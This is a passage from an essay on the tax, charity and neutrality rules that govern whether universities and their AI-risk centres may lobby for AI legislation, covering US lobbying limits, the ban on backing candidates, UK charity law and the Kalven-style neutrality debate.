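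Courts have given some guidance on how much lobbying counts as substantial. In *Seasongood v Commissioner* (1955), an appeals court held that lobbying was not substantial at about 5 per cent of an organisation's activities. In *Haswell v United States* (1974), another court held that 16 to 20 per cent of spending was substantial. But in the *Christian Echoes* case of 1972, about a ministry that urged its audience to write to Congress in support of school prayer, the judges refused to use a percentage. IRS lawyers suggested in 1975 that 5 per cent would be a sensible threshold for closer auditing and that 10 per cent would be too high. Many advisers now treat 5 per cent as safe, although the IRS has never promised this.

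Preparing to lobby can also count as lobbying. In 1960 a court decided that members of the League of Women Voters were preparing to influence legislation when they met to work out the league's positions on public questions. By the same reasoning, the weeks a centre spends planning a campaign for a bill could count, along with the day its director visits Congress.

An organisation that lobbies too much in a single year may lose its tax exemption, and all its income then becomes taxable. It also owes a tax of 5 per cent of that year's lobbying spending. Managers who approved the spending, knowing that the organisation would probably lose its exemption, can owe another 5 per cent between them.

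### The expenditure test

Charities complained that the vagueness of this test invited selective enforcement, and in 1976 Congress gave them an alternative, the expenditure test under section 501(h). An organisation can elect it by filing a short form. After that only its spending matters, so volunteers' time no longer counts. Churches and private foundations cannot elect this test.

The allowance depends on "exempt-purpose expenditure", roughly what the organisation spends on its charitable work, excluding most fundraising costs. According to the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*, an organisation may spend on lobbying:

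- 20 per cent of the first $500,000;
- 15 per cent of the next $500,000;
- 10 per cent of the next $500,000;
- 5 per cent of anything above $1.5 million, until the allowance reaches $1 million.

A university may spend its whole lobbying allowance on direct lobbying of legislators and officials, but no more than a quarter of it on grassroots lobbying, meaning appeals to the public to act.

A research nonprofit that spends $2 million a year may spend up to $250,000 of it on lobbying. The three lower bands allow $100,000, $75,000 and $50,000, and 5 per cent of the $500,000 above the last threshold of $1.5 million adds $25,000. The allowance reaches its $1 million cap at $17 million of spending, where the lower bands contribute $225,000 and 5 per cent of the remaining $15.5 million contributes $775,000.

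| Annual exempt-purpose spending | Lobbying allowance | Share of spending | Grassroots limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $500,000 | $100,000 | 20% | $25,000 |
| $1 million | $175,000 | 17.5% | $43,750 |
| $2 million | $250,000 | 12.5% | $62,500 |
| $17 million | $1 million | 5.9% | $250,000 |
| $5 billion | $1 million | 0.02% | $250,000 |

The penalties are milder than under the default test. An organisation that exceeds a spending limit pays a 25 per cent tax on the excess. If the $2 million nonprofit spent $300,000 on lobbying, it would owe $12,500. If it spent $100,000, all on grassroots lobbying, it would be within its total limit but $37,500 over its grassroots limit, and would owe $9,375. An organisation that exceeds both limits pays the tax on the larger excess.

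An organisation loses its exemption only if it overspends persistently. The regulation, as reproduced by FindLaw, sets the threshold at 150 per cent of the organisation's total allowances for the "base years", normally four years. The $2 million nonprofit's allowances over four years come to $1 million, so it would lose its exemption only if it spent more than $1.5 million on lobbying in that period, or more than $375,000 on grassroots lobbying.

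### Why a large university may prefer the vaguer test

David Vladeck, a Georgetown law professor quoted by Barry and Karin, advises charities to elect the expenditure test because it is clearer and usually allows more lobbying. But when Barry and Karin sampled the tax filings of 54 universities, only eight of the 43 that reported lobbying had made the election. Georgetown was one of the eight, while New York University used the default test. The filings are well over a decade old, so the proportion may have changed.

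The expenditure test's $1 million cap is a likely reason. For a university that spends $5 billion a year, 5 per cent would be $250 million. No court has said that a university may lobby on anything like that scale, and the 5 per cent figure is only a rule of thumb. But even 0.1 per cent of the budget would be $5 million, and almost anyone would consider that share insubstantial. A large university can therefore tolerate the vagueness of the default test, whereas a small nonprofit may come close to the limit and so needs to know exactly where it lies.

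The whole university also shares one lobbying allowance. Universities employ lobbyists to ask for research funding and student aid, and that work generally counts towards it. If a university that had elected the expenditure test already spent $800,000 a year on this lobbying, its medical school, law clinics and AI centre would have $200,000 left to share.

Suppose a centre spent its entire $5 million annual budget on lobbying for a ban on superintelligence. At a university that spends $5 billion a year, this would be 0.1 per cent of spending and would almost certainly not endanger the university's tax exemption under the default test. Under the expenditure test, the centre's lobbying would put the university at least $4 million over its annual allowance and cost it $1 million a year in tax. After four years, the university would have spent $20 million on lobbying, far above the $6 million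 at which it would lose its exemption.

Barry and Karin think it highly unlikely that one clinic's lobbying could ever be a substantial part of a university's activities, and the same is true of a research centre of similar size. A centre is more likely to go wrong by failing to report its lobbying. A private university must disclose all its lobbying, however little, in its annual return to the IRS, so a centre needs to record the time and money it spends on it and give the university that record. The returns are public, and opponents can use them. In 2012 the campaign group Common Cause complained to the IRS about the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative charity that drafts model bills for state legislators, and Barry and Karin warned that a university clinic could face a similar complaint.

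### What does not count as lobbying

Much of what a policy researcher does falls outside both limits. Trying to influence a regulator's rules is not lobbying, because regulations are not legislation. If the Commerce Department proposed a rule on reporting the training of large AI models, a centre could send comments, meet the officials and press them to make the rule stricter without using any of its university's allowance. In Britain the equivalent would be political activity. But asking an official to help get a bill through Congress can count as lobbying.

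Under the regulations for the expenditure test, a treaty that needs the Senate's consent counts as legislation once American representatives begin to negotiate their position with other countries. A general call for a treaty to slow AI would not be lobbying before that point, but a campaign about a treaty already under negotiation could count as lobbying.

The most useful exception for researchers is "nonpartisan analysis, study, or research". Under the expenditure test, work can qualify even if it supports or opposes a particular bill. It must set out the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to reach their own conclusions. The organisation must also distribute it to more than one side of the debate and not directly ask readers to contact a legislator. Vladeck expects books, white papers and substantial reports to qualify, but not the one- or two-page handouts that campaigners give to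 legislators' staff.

A centre could therefore write a report on whether AI models deceive their testers, discuss the evidence against its own view, and conclude that Congress should pass a specific licensing bill. Publishing the report online and sending it to every member of the relevant committee would not be lobbying under the expenditure test. But if the report cost $300,000 and the centre sent it to a large mailing list a month later with a request to call senators, the whole cost could count as grassroots spending. That would put even the largest university over its $250,000 limit.

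The default test has a narrower version of this exception. It appears not to cover work that advocates passing or rejecting legislation, so the report on deceptive models might count as lobbying from the start. This is somewhat uncertain, because congressional tax staff have said the broader exceptions generally apply to all public charities.

Discussion of broad social problems is also exempt, even if legislators are considering the same subject. A lecturer may say that AI could escape human control and that governments will have to respond. The exemption ends when the lecturer discusses the merits of a specific proposal or directly asks the audience to act on legislation.

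Technical advice to a committee is exempt under the expenditure test if the committee asks for it in writing, even if the advice supports a bill. The request must come in the name of the committee or another official body, not just from one senator, and the reply must be available to every member of that body. The IRS reached a similar result under the default test in 1970, when it ruled that a university whose representative testified on a pending bill at a committee's request had not attempted to influence legislation, because it was passively responding to an invitation.

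The self-defence exception covers direct lobbying about an organisation's own existence, powers, duties or tax status, though the default test does not expressly include it. A university could use the exception to oppose a bill removing its tax exemption, but could hardly use it to support a law on AI companies.

### The six acts under both tests

The table assumes that the researcher acts for the university. Lobbying in a purely personal capacity does not count towards the university's limit.

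| Act | Substantial part test | Expenditure test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Publish a finding of danger | Not lobbying, unless the paper goes on to advocate legislation | Not lobbying, even if a full and fair paper supports a bill |
| 2. Answer a committee's written request | Not lobbying | Not lobbying |
| 3. Sign a public letter for a halt | Probably lobbying if the halt needs a law | Usually not lobbying |
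| 4. Ask legislators to pass a named bill | Lobbying | Direct lobbying |
| 5. Urge the public to write to legislators | Lobbying | Grassroots lobbying if it concerns specific legislation |
| 6. Back a candidate | Illegal | Illegal |

The two tests differ most over public letters. Under the default test, an organisation lobbies if it advocates legislation, even when nobody has introduced a bill. A university that signed the 2025 statement on superintelligence should therefore probably report this as lobbying. Under the expenditure test, a message to the public is grassroots lobbying only if it refers to specific legislation, expresses a view on it and encourages readers to act. The statement names no bill and contains no request to contact a legislator. A letter to senators about a particular proposal would be direct lobbying even without a call to action.

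In most cases the difference has little practical effect, because signing a letter costs almost nothing. But a centre that spent months recruiting signatories for a letter and publicising it would use a lot of staff time, and the publicity itself is relevant under the default test.

Lobbying for a named bill is inexpensive. Two weeks of work by a researcher who earns $200,000 and works 240 days a year costs the university about $8,300 in salary. With overheads at half of salary, the total is $12,500, or 1.25 per cent of the $1 million maximum allowance. The 2024 letter supporting California's SB 1047 would have cost far less. Asking the governor to sign a bill also counts as lobbying, because the expenditure test covers communications with officials who take part in making legislation.

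Urging the public to write to legislators counts against the smaller limit on grassroots lobbying. Giving out a legislator's telephone number or providing a petition addressed to legislators counts as encouraging people to act, even if the speaker never says "write to your senator".

### The ban on candidates

The ban on supporting or opposing candidates covers any amount of activity, however small. It dates from 1954 and is known as the Johnson Amendment after Lyndon Johnson, who proposed it as a senator. An organisation that breaks it can lose its tax exemption and owes a 10 per cent tax on the money it spent on the violation.

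Cases are difficult when a university discusses a policy associated with someone who is standing for election. Under the main IRS guidance, from 2007, it matters whether the message names a candidate, approves or disapproves of the candidate's position, appears close to the vote or mentions the election. A centre could publish a paper in February that praises a senator's AI bill, but if it sent supporters the same praise in late October with a reminder to vote, the IRS could reasonably treat this as campaigning.

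Churches recently came close to winning an exception to the ban. National Religious Broadcasters, a Christian media association, sued with others in 2024 to stop the ban from applying to religious groups. In July 2025 the IRS agreed to a settlement under which two churches could endorse candidates. A Texas judge refused to approve it on 31 March 2026 and dismissed the case, according to Bloomberg Government's *Church Political Speech Leeway Shifts to IRS After Court Ruling* (2026). The judge's reason was that federal law prevents courts from interfering in the assessment of tax, as Leddy's *Court Strikes Down Proposed Settlement in Johnson Amendment Case* explains. The judge did not decide whether the ban was constitutional.

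A few days later, the Treasury Department announced that it would write new guidance, but only for religious organisations. On 21 September the Justice Department argued in a brief that denying tax exemption to religious groups that endorse candidates violates their constitutional rights, as Brumley (2026) reports in *Battle over Johnson Amendment continues in court*. The Justice Department asked the appeals court to revive the case.

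None of this gives a secular university permission to endorse a candidate. The law firm Holtzman Vogel advises in its election-year guide, *Religious Organizations and Political Activity* (2026), that the ban remains in force for all 501(c)(3) organisations. The IRS "is not litigating Johnson Amendment cases", according to Hamill's *Who Has Standing to Challenge the Johnson Amendment?* (2026). But even if the agency tolerates endorsements by churches, it could still act against a university whose politics the government disliked.

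### Grants, disclosure and state law

A centre may have no money to lobby with even if its university is far below the lobbying limit. Federal rules generally bar grant recipients from using grant money to lobby. Barry and Karin list several overlapping sources for this ban, including the White House budget office's rules on grant costs, conditions in annual spending laws, and the Byrd Amendment, which bars recipients from using federal money to lobby for federal grants and contracts. A centre with a federal grant to test AI models can generally use it to publish the results and to give a legislature technical information about the project on request, but it would need other money to campaign for a bill.

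Private foundations, which fund a good deal of research on AI risk, face stricter lobbying rules than universities. A private foundation is a charity that usually gets its money from one family or company and makes grants from it. If it spends money on lobbying, it owes a tax of 20 per cent of the amount, and a much larger one if it does not correct the mistake. It also may not earmark a grant for lobbying, which means agreeing with the recipient, in writing or orally, that the grant will pay for lobbying.

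A foundation can still support a university that lobbies, either with an unrestricted grant or by funding a particular project. A project grant may not exceed the part of the project's budget set aside for work other than lobbying. If a centre planned a $1 million project that included $100,000 of lobbying, a foundation could give up to $900,000, and the centre would have to find the rest elsewhere. Many centres depend on project grants, so this rule may restrict them more than the limit on the university does.

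The federal Lobbying Disclosure Act is a separate law that requires organisations to register and publish reports on their lobbying, but does not limit it. Political Law Briefing's *Lobbying* (2026), by the law firm Venable, explains that a nonprofit may have to register if an employee spends more than 20 per cent of working time on lobbying. A centre's director could exceed that threshold by lobbying for a little over one day a week. A university that already employs registered lobbyists would have to include the director's work in its reports.

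Unlike tax law, the Act's definition of lobbying also covers efforts to influence federal regulations and executive policy, so a private meeting with a senior White House official about AI testing could count for disclosure but not towards the tax limit. The definition excludes testimony to a congressional committee, public articles and speeches, written answers to an official's request, and comments in response to a published notice.

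State universities such as Berkeley may be exempt from federal income tax as arms of a state government, and some do not file the return in which private universities report their lobbying. State laws on lobbyist registration differ in what they count as lobbying and in how much of it triggers a report. In *Stanson v Mott* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that officials may use public funds to give voters a fair account of a ballot measure, but not to campaign for one side without clear legal authority. If Californians voted on a measure to restrict AI, researchers at Berkeley could use university resources to explain the evidence but not to run the campaign.

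### Tax status as a political weapon

Since 2025 the federal government has threatened universities' tax-exempt status for reasons unrelated to lobbying. That year President Trump threatened to revoke Harvard's exemption during a wider dispute with the university, and Harvard replied that there was no legal basis for doing so. ABC News' *Trump administration pushes to remove tax exemption for private colleges* (2026) notes that laws prohibit the IRS from targeting organisations for their ideology and bar federal officials from directing its investigations.

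In September 2026 the Treasury proposed a rule under which a private school or university would lose its tax exemption if it discriminated by race. The rule would treat scholarships and other programmes meant to help minority students as discrimination. It would apply to tax years beginning after 31 May 2027, and the government estimates that it could affect up to 18,000 institutions. Tim Shaw (2026) reports in *Officials, law firms, oppose proposed private school exemption rules* that House Democrats, state attorneys general and law firms have asked the Treasury to withdraw or narrow the rule.

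Bob Jones University, a Christian institution in South Carolina, lost its tax exemption in the 1970s because it banned interracial dating and marriage. The Supreme Court upheld the revocation in 1983, ruling that a charity may not act against fundamental public policy. That precedent would be hard to extend to a university that asked for a law on AI, since petitioning Congress is a constitutional right and section 501(c)(3) permits some lobbying.

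A university's lawyers might still be nervous, because an audit is expensive even if the university wins, and the vague default test gives a hostile official more to argue about than a dollar limit would. The government also has faster ways to apply pressure. In March 2025 it put $9 billion of federal funding connected with Harvard under review, according to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Weathers a Year of Turmoil* (2026). A university that hesitates to let its AI centre criticise federal policy may be more worried about its research grants than the lobbying limit.

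### Purpose in Britain, quantity in America

In 1930 Hand judged political work by whether it supported a charitable purpose, much as English law does now. Congress dropped that test for lobbying in 1934. As a result, if an English and an American university both campaigned for a ban on superintelligence, the English university's governors would have to explain how the campaign advances education or research, while the American university would have to show that it was a small part of its activities or cost less than the allowance.

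The English and US rules overlap. The Charity Commission does not let political activity become a charity's continuing and sole activity, which is partly a question of amount. US regulations also deny 501(c)(3) status to an organisation that campaigns for legislation if its main objective can be achieved only through that legislation. An independent group founded to obtain a statutory ban on superintelligence could fail on that ground in the US, much as it would in England. A university would not fail this test, because its main objective is education.

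An English university would have to refuse £5 million given to secure a ban. An American university with a $5 billion budget could probably take $5 million from an individual for the same campaign under the default test without endangering its exemption, although the donor probably could not deduct the gift. The British rule can be more generous to small organisations. A British charity that promoted independent research on AI could spend half of a £5 million budget pressing for a law to give researchers access to the most powerful models, if its trustees had good reason to think this was the best way to further its purpose. An American nonprofit with the same aim and $5 million to spend could use no more than $400,000 of it for lobbying under the expenditure test.

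## The case for universities and their centres taking no side

Charity law and tax law allow a large university to campaign extensively for a law on AI, but many academics and several free speech groups think it should not. They argue that a university's official opinions make it harder for its staff to disagree, and that it contributes most to politics by letting individual scholars speak for themselves. On this view, a professor may freely call for a ban on superintelligence, but the university should take no position.

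### The Kalven Report

The classic statement of this view is the University of Chicago's *Kalven Report* (1967), written by seven professors and chaired by the law professor Harry Kalven. They first reviewed the university's earlier disputes, including one over whether to give military draft authorities the class ranks of its male students.

Kalven's committee started from a university's purpose, which is to discover, improve and spread knowledge. A university that does this well will upset people, because its members keep criticising existing arrangements and proposing new ones. But they do so as individuals. The university is only "the home and sponsor of critics" and should not become a critic itself.

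The main argument is that a university has no fair procedure for deciding what its members collectively think about a war or a bill. People join a party or a lobby because they share its aims, and can leave if they change their minds, but they join a university to teach, study and do research. The university could hold a vote, but the losing side would then be working for an institution that had officially declared them wrong. Suppose 60 per cent of a university's computer scientists wanted a ban on superintelligence. They could already say so under their own names. An official call for a ban would add some prestige to their opinion and put the other 40 per cent at odds with their employer.

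The committee also thought that a university's influence depends on its integrity and intellectual competence, not on its wealth or political contacts. It warned against a university becoming "a second-rate political force or influence".

The committee described its rule as a "heavy presumption" and made two exceptions. A university must defend itself when society, or part of it, threatens its mission and free inquiry. It also has to act as an institution when it owns property, accepts money, awards honours or joins other organisations. In rare cases, it may have to consider whether such conduct is compatible with "paramount social values". Whether to hold shares in an AI company would be such a question. The economist George Stigler, a member of the committee, dissented from the second exception. He wanted the university to conduct its business honourably but never to use that business to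 promote moral or political values.

Individuals keep "the fullest freedom" to take part in politics and protest. Daniel Holz's Existential Risk Laboratory is part of the University of Chicago, so its members work under this rule. They can sign letters and lobby senators on their own behalf, but they should not expect the university to join them.

### Harvard's reasons

Harvard adopted a similar rule in May 2024, after months of argument over what its leaders had said about the Hamas attack on Israel and the war in Gaza. The university and its leaders no longer issue official statements on public matters that do not directly affect its "core function" of research, teaching and learning. Noah Feldman, a law professor who co-chaired the working group behind the rule, explained it in The Harvard Gazette's *When should Harvard speak out?* (2024): "Harvard isn't a government. It shouldn't have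 a foreign policy or a domestic policy."

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech group, quotes the Harvard working group's reasons in *In big win for campus free speech, Harvard won't issue statements*. A university damages its credibility when it speaks officially outside its institutional expertise. Once it comments on some issues, competing sides will press it to comment on nearly all of them. Choosing a side can also make members who disagree feel that they do not belong.

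Feldman and his co-chair, the philosopher Alison Simmons, say this is not neutrality, because a university has to fight for values such as open inquiry. In *Harvard's Institutional Voice*, Sethi quotes their example of Harvard's defence of affirmative action in the Supreme Court from 1978 to 2023. The co-chairs think this defence arguably broke Kalven's principles but was proper under their own, because admissions are part of a university's core function. FIRE treats the choice between "neutrality" and "restraint" as a difference in wording.

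Harvard's argument from expertise is a good reason for its president, who has no special knowledge of superintelligence, to stay silent on it, but a poor reason for silence from a centre that has studied the subject for ten years. Yet Harvard applies the rule to expert units too. Under its September 2024 guidance, the School of Public Health should not officially endorse or oppose a health insurance law, and the economics department should not take a position on tax cuts. Kalven's argument explains these examples better than Harvard's, because an economics department knows a great deal about tax, but some of its members will disagree with whatever it announces.

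### Ahmed on dissent

The best-known defender of neutrality in England is Arif Ahmed, a philosopher who is director for freedom of speech and academic freedom at the Office for Students, the university regulator. Ahmed (2025), in *Freedom of speech and academic freedom*, borrows a distinction from the political philosopher Michael Oakeshott. The members of an "enterprise association", such as an army or a bassoon factory, share a goal, and its rules serve that goal, so bassoon makers cannot spend their paid time carving flutes. The members of a "civil association" have their own goals, like motorists on the same road, and the rules only stop them from colliding. Ahmed thinks a university is a civil association, and that leaders who see it as an enterprise will naturally try to stop staff from undermining its "brand".

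If a university adopted preventing superintelligence as a corporate goal, a computer scientist who thought the danger was exaggerated would be in the same position as the flute carver. Ahmed told a conference in March 2026 that official political statements may have a "chilling effect", particularly on academics with short-term contracts, according to Times Higher Education's *Arif Ahmed urges university leaders to stay ‘politically neutral’* (2026). He added that the more senior people are, the harder it is for them to give an opinion without appearing to speak for the institution.

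The evidence for this effect is weak. Ahmed cites a poll of about 1,200 academics in England, in which 21 per cent did not feel free to discuss controversial topics in their teaching and 16 per cent in their research. The poll shows that many academics hold back, but it does not show that official statements are the cause. A quarter of those who did not feel free in their teaching mentioned fear of physical attack, which a neutrality policy would do little to reduce. A better test would compare what staff were willing to say before and after their university took a position.

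Even so, the mechanism is easy to imagine in a small research centre. A researcher on a two-year contract finds that a model is less deceptive than expected. The centre has publicly called for a ban, its main donor supports the ban, and its director will decide whether to renew the contract. The researcher has an obvious reason to play down the result. A neutrality policy would help only a little, because everyone at the centre would still know what the director and the donor thought.

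Wonkhe's *We need to talk about Kalven* argues that enforced neutrality also has a chilling effect, because it can give academics the impression that activism is unprofessional. It accuses Ahmed of presenting an American doctrine as a requirement of English law, but his statement in March only recommended neutrality, in which he saw "a lot of value".

### Whether charity law already requires it

Wilde (2025), in *Universities and the rule against political charities*, goes further than Ahmed and argues that political neutrality is "already effectively a legal requirement for almost all universities", because almost all of them are charities. Wilde relies particularly on the cases in which judges refused to treat propaganda as education, and wants people to understand and enforce the existing law better.

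Alumni For Free Speech (AFFS), a campaign group, supports neutrality just as firmly but reads the law differently. In *Institutional Neutrality* (2026), AFFS accepts that universities have no direct legal or regulatory duty to be neutral, but it sees a "strong compliance need" for neutrality because a university that takes sides is more likely to break its other legal duties.

Part of this disagreement is over what "neutral" means. Charity law bars party politics and propaganda, but it lets a university campaign for legislation that furthers its purposes, so it does not demand the silence that Kalven's committee wanted. A university that studied AI with an open mind and then officially recommended a licensing law could pass the test in Wilde's earlier article on law reform, because that test concerns how an institution reaches its conclusion. The university could still break Kalven's rule,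 because his committee objected to an institution announcing a conclusion at all.

Some universities have written the charity-law position into their policies. Arts University Bournemouth, for example, promises to stay out of politics unless an issue is "in direct support of its charitable aims".

### Whether neutrality lowers legal risk

AFFS argues that taking an official side makes it harder for a university to defend itself against claims under the Equality Act 2010. The Act makes a university liable for harassment and discrimination by its employees at work, unless it took all reasonable steps to prevent them. According to AFFS, a university that takes a side in effect tells its staff that the other side is wrong, and some of them may conclude that they can mistreat colleagues who disagree.

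The best example is the Open University. In January 2024 an employment tribunal found it liable for discrimination and harassment suffered by Jo Phoenix, a professor with gender-critical beliefs, roughly the view that biological sex is fixed and matters in law and policy. The university had failed to protect Phoenix because it feared seeming to support those beliefs. A review it commissioned afterwards recommended institutional neutrality. But the university could have protected Phoenix without a neutrality policy, and a nervous university might use one as an excuse to do nothing.

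AFFS's other main example has fared badly. In March 2025 the Office for Students fined the University of Sussex £585,000 over its policy on trans and non-binary equality. The regulator had opened its investigation in 2021, after student protests against Kathleen Stock, a gender-critical philosopher. Sussex had based the policy on a template that about ten other universities also used. In AFFS's view, Sussex would probably have avoided the fine by staying neutral on a contested subject.

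The High Court, in *The University of Sussex v The Office for Students* (2026), quashed the fine on 29 April. Mrs Justice Lieven held that the equality policy was not a "governing document", so the regulator had no power to find that it breached the relevant condition. She also found that the regulator had misunderstood the law on free speech and academic freedom, and had not taken proper account of the university's separate free speech code. It had not asked whether Sussex had already put things right, and had decided with a closed mind because it wanted a test case. AFFS expected an appeal, but the Office for Students has since ruled one out, according to Pinsent Masons' *OfS criticised by High Court for ‘closed mind’*.

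AFFS can therefore no longer present the fine as a penalty for taking sides. The judgment did not clear the policy entirely, since Sussex accepted that the 2018 version breached the condition. That version controlled what staff could say, requiring course materials to represent trans people positively and threatening discipline for "transphobic propaganda". A university that asked Parliament to regulate AI would express an opinion without telling anybody else what to say. Its risk would be closer to Sussex's if it ordered lecturers to teach that superintelligence will probably kill everyone.

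Lieven's attention to the free speech code suggests that a university can also reduce its risk by protecting dissenters in writing. Falmouth University, for example, usually avoids official positions, but when it takes one, it promises that staff and students may criticise that position "without institutional penalty or disapproval". AFFS marks Falmouth's policy down for allowing too many exceptions, although the promise directly addresses the harm that AFFS fears.

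Neutrality probably lowers legal risk somewhat, because a university with fewer official positions has fewer to defend. The risk may also have changed since the Sussex investigation. Pinsent Masons notes that new free speech duties, in force since August 2025, may supersede some of the judge's points about the regulator's powers. But AFFS's cases are weak evidence that a university would be sued for supporting an AI bill, because they all concern beliefs about sex and gender, which discrimination law protects.

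### How many universities have adopted it

By early 2023, only three American institutions had formally committed to Kalven's principles, according to FIRE's spokesman, quoted in The College Fix's *Fewer than 1 in 10 universities have institutional neutrality policies*. Heterodox Academy's *The Rising Tide of Institutional Statement Neutrality* counted at least 148 North American universities and colleges with a neutrality policy by the end of 2024. The group, an academic membership organization, compiled its list from news reports and information from members. A later version had 157 names, while FIRE's list at that time had only 30, largely because FIRE counts a state university system once and Heterodox Academy counts every campus. Even 157 is a small share of the more than 2,600 four-year colleges in the United States.

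In Britain, AFFS searched the published policies of 175 universities and found a commitment to neutrality at 32 of them, or 18 per cent. It may have missed some policies, but it also counted generously, including De Montfort University, whose policy is mainly about party politics.

The number of universities with such a policy in the Russell Group, which has 24 research universities, rose from three in January 2024 to seven in January 2026. A different campaign group made the earlier count, so more thorough searching may explain part of the rise. The seven are Birmingham, Bristol, Edinburgh, Imperial, King's College London, the London School of Economics and Queen Mary. Cambridge is not among them, so its Centre for the Study of Existential Risk does not appear to work under such a policy.

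All the organisations behind these figures campaign for neutrality. AFFS will include neutrality in a future ranking of universities and warns universities without a neutrality policy that they may look like "laggards".

### Neutrality by order of the government

State law requires some American universities to stay neutral. Ohio's Senate Bill 1, which took effect in June 2025, makes the state's public universities declare that they will not endorse or oppose any controversial belief or policy as institutions, except on matters that directly affect their funding or mission. The law lists climate policy as an example of a controversial subject. It does not list AI, but after the heavy spending on AI in the 2026 midterm elections, an Ohio university would struggle to argue that a bill on superintelligence was uncontroversial. A narrower North Carolina law from 2017 stops public universities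 from acting on political controversies in a way that requires students or staff to express a particular view.

The federal government has tried to use funding to make universities neutral. In October 2025 the Trump administration offered nine universities a "compact" that promised favourable access to federal money in return for a long list of commitments. One was that employees, when representing the university, would not speak about political events unless the events directly affected the university. That clause could easily have covered the director of an AI centre. MIT refused within days, and its president wrote that scientific funding should depend on scientific merit alone.

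The American Association of University Professors, which has wider objections to neutrality, points out in *On Institutional Neutrality* (2025) that neutrality's effect on academic freedom depends partly on whether a university adopts it or has it imposed. Kalven's committee would have had reason to agree, because it wanted universities to be independent of "political fashions, passions, and pressures", and a condition attached to federal money is political pressure. Such a condition also lets officials decide what counts as neutral, so they could punish a centre that criticised the president's AI policy and ignore one that praised it. A person can consistently want every university to choose neutrality while opposing any government requirement to do so.

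### Whether the policies bind research centres

Kalven's committee wrote about "the university" and did not mention departments or centres. Most of the British policies AFFS collected do not mention them either.

| Policy | What it rules out | Does it mention centres? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chicago, 1967 | Collective action or opinions on "the political and social issues of the day" | No |
| Harvard, 2024 | Official statements on matters outside the core function | Yes, including their directors |
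| Imperial and Queen Mary | An institutional position on "political, cultural and religious debates", unless the council agrees to one that advances the charity's purposes | No |
| Birmingham | Official positions on contentious matters, and joining organisations that would require one | No |
| Bath | The same as Birmingham, but only "normally" | No |
| Winchester | Official statements on public matters that do not directly affect teaching, research and learning | No |
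| AFFS's model policy | Positions on political, social and moral issues, unless the law or the core functions require them | Yes, as "component parts" |

A policy that mentions only "the University" may or may not cover its centres. A centre is legally part of its university, so a strict reader would include it. But Imperial's wording refers to an "institutional position", which a reader could fairly take to mean one adopted by the council or the president. A centre at Imperial that wanted to endorse an AI bill would be wise to ask the university first.

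Harvard's guidance is much clearer. It covers anything a centre posts on its own website, and it treats signing a petition as making a statement. Under this guidance, the director of an AI risk centre could publish a finding of danger, write a newspaper article supporting a bill and sign the 2025 call for a prohibition on superintelligence, provided the director made clear that these were personal views. The centre itself could not sign the call, and presumably it could not use its newsletter to ask readers to write to Congress.

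The guidance allows units whose work is "inherently advocacy-oriented" to recommend policies in reports and white papers if the recommendations rest on academic evidence or reasoning, and not on assertion or the views of other groups. A Harvard centre could therefore publish a study of how a ban on superintelligence might work and conclude that Congress should pass one, but it could not call for the ban simply because thousands of people had signed a letter.

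Several people at Harvard think the rule covers too many levels of the university. An opinion article in The Harvard Crimson (2024) argued that the public is unlikely to think the head of a centre speaks for the university. Archon Fung, who directs a centre on democratic governance, worried that extending the rule "all the way down" would chill the speech it was meant to protect, Chen and Robinson reported in *Harvard Issues New Guidance on Policy Restricting Official University Statements*. They also found that Harvard had said little about how, or whether, it would enforce the rule.

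The reply to the critics is Kalven's argument about minorities, which applies with more force to a small unit. A dissenter can find allies in a university of several thousand academics, but may be the only one in a centre of thirty and will probably need a reference from its director.

### A centre that exists to prevent catastrophe

Fung's centre supports democracy, but it did not reach that position by studying all the ways of governing people. He called it "a prior normative commitment that informs our work" and thought a centre should be open about such commitments. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk likewise lists reducing the risk of human extinction as its first aim. If a university should take no side, it is not obvious that it can house a centre with such a goal.

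Defenders of neutrality have a good answer to part of this. Harvard's co-chairs never asked a university to do without values, and almost everyone opposes human extinction. A cancer institute assumes that cancer is bad, and no one calls it partisan for that. People disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe and what governments should do about the risk, but a centre can study both questions while leaving them open. A university that houses the centre acts as the "sponsor of critics" without endorsing what they say, provided it would also house a researcher who thought the subject overblown.

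Kalven's exception for threats to the university's mission is a poor basis for official campaigning on AI risk. The argument that extinction would end all teaching and research is too broad here for the same reason as in charity law. The committee's examples were loyalty oaths and legislative investigations, which threatened free inquiry directly. It wrote during the Vietnam War and the nuclear arms race and made no exception for either.

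The answer is less convincing about how a centre chooses its staff and projects. Founders who are alarmed about AI tend to attract donors and applicants who are alarmed too. A centre could avoid official statements and still never employ anyone who doubted its premise, and none of the policies in the table would prevent this. To meet the objection, a defender of neutrality must also ask the centre to hire people who think the risk is small and to publish their results when they appear to be right.

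Letting a centre publish a white paper in favour of a bill, but not endorse the bill on its home page, makes a real difference to the centre's own researchers. A white paper has named authors and sets out reasons, and a colleague who finds a mistake in it can publish a reply in the ordinary way, whereas a colleague who publicly disputed the centre's official position would be contradicting their employer. The distinction is still somewhat artificial for readers, who would learn much the same from either.

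## The case for researchers advocating from their university posts

Other academics think that researchers who see a grave danger in AI should argue openly, from their university posts, for laws to reduce it. Defenders of neutrality already accept that a professor may sign a letter or lobby a senator in a personal capacity. Supporters of advocacy go further. They consider this work part of an academic's job, and some would also let a research centre or department speak as a body. Their position has no founding document comparable to the Kalven Report. The arguments for it come from charity lawyers, the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) and AI scientists who have signed public letters.

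### Freedom that charities do not use

Some charities campaign less than the law allows. In CC9, its guidance on campaigning, the Charity Commission says that some "have been overly cautious, and inclined to self-censor their campaigning activity". The Commission therefore describes what charities may do before setting out the limits. Research by the Commission and others had found that some trustees did not know how much freedom they had to campaign.

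In America, Barry and Karin conclude that professors who teach in law clinics have "little to fear" from lobbying once they understand the rules. They think these professors will almost never count as lobbyists under the federal disclosure law. They also suggest sometimes asking an official for a formal request, so that the written answer is exempt from disclosure. An AI researcher could ask for one if a Senate office called for advice on a bill, though a request from a single office would not meet the exception in tax law.

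This is weaker support for AI researchers than it looks. The Commission was writing about charities in general, in the years just after the Charities Act 2006. In the same guidance, it tells trustees that they don't have to campaign and should not feel under outside pressure to do so. Barry and Karin's reassurance covers only legal penalties, and a professor with nothing to fear from the IRS may still have good reason to fear a donor or a hostile government. In three prominent cases in 2025, American law clinics or their teachers came under threat because of their work. Showing that advocacy is lawful also doesn't show that anyone ought to engage in it.

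### The duty to warn

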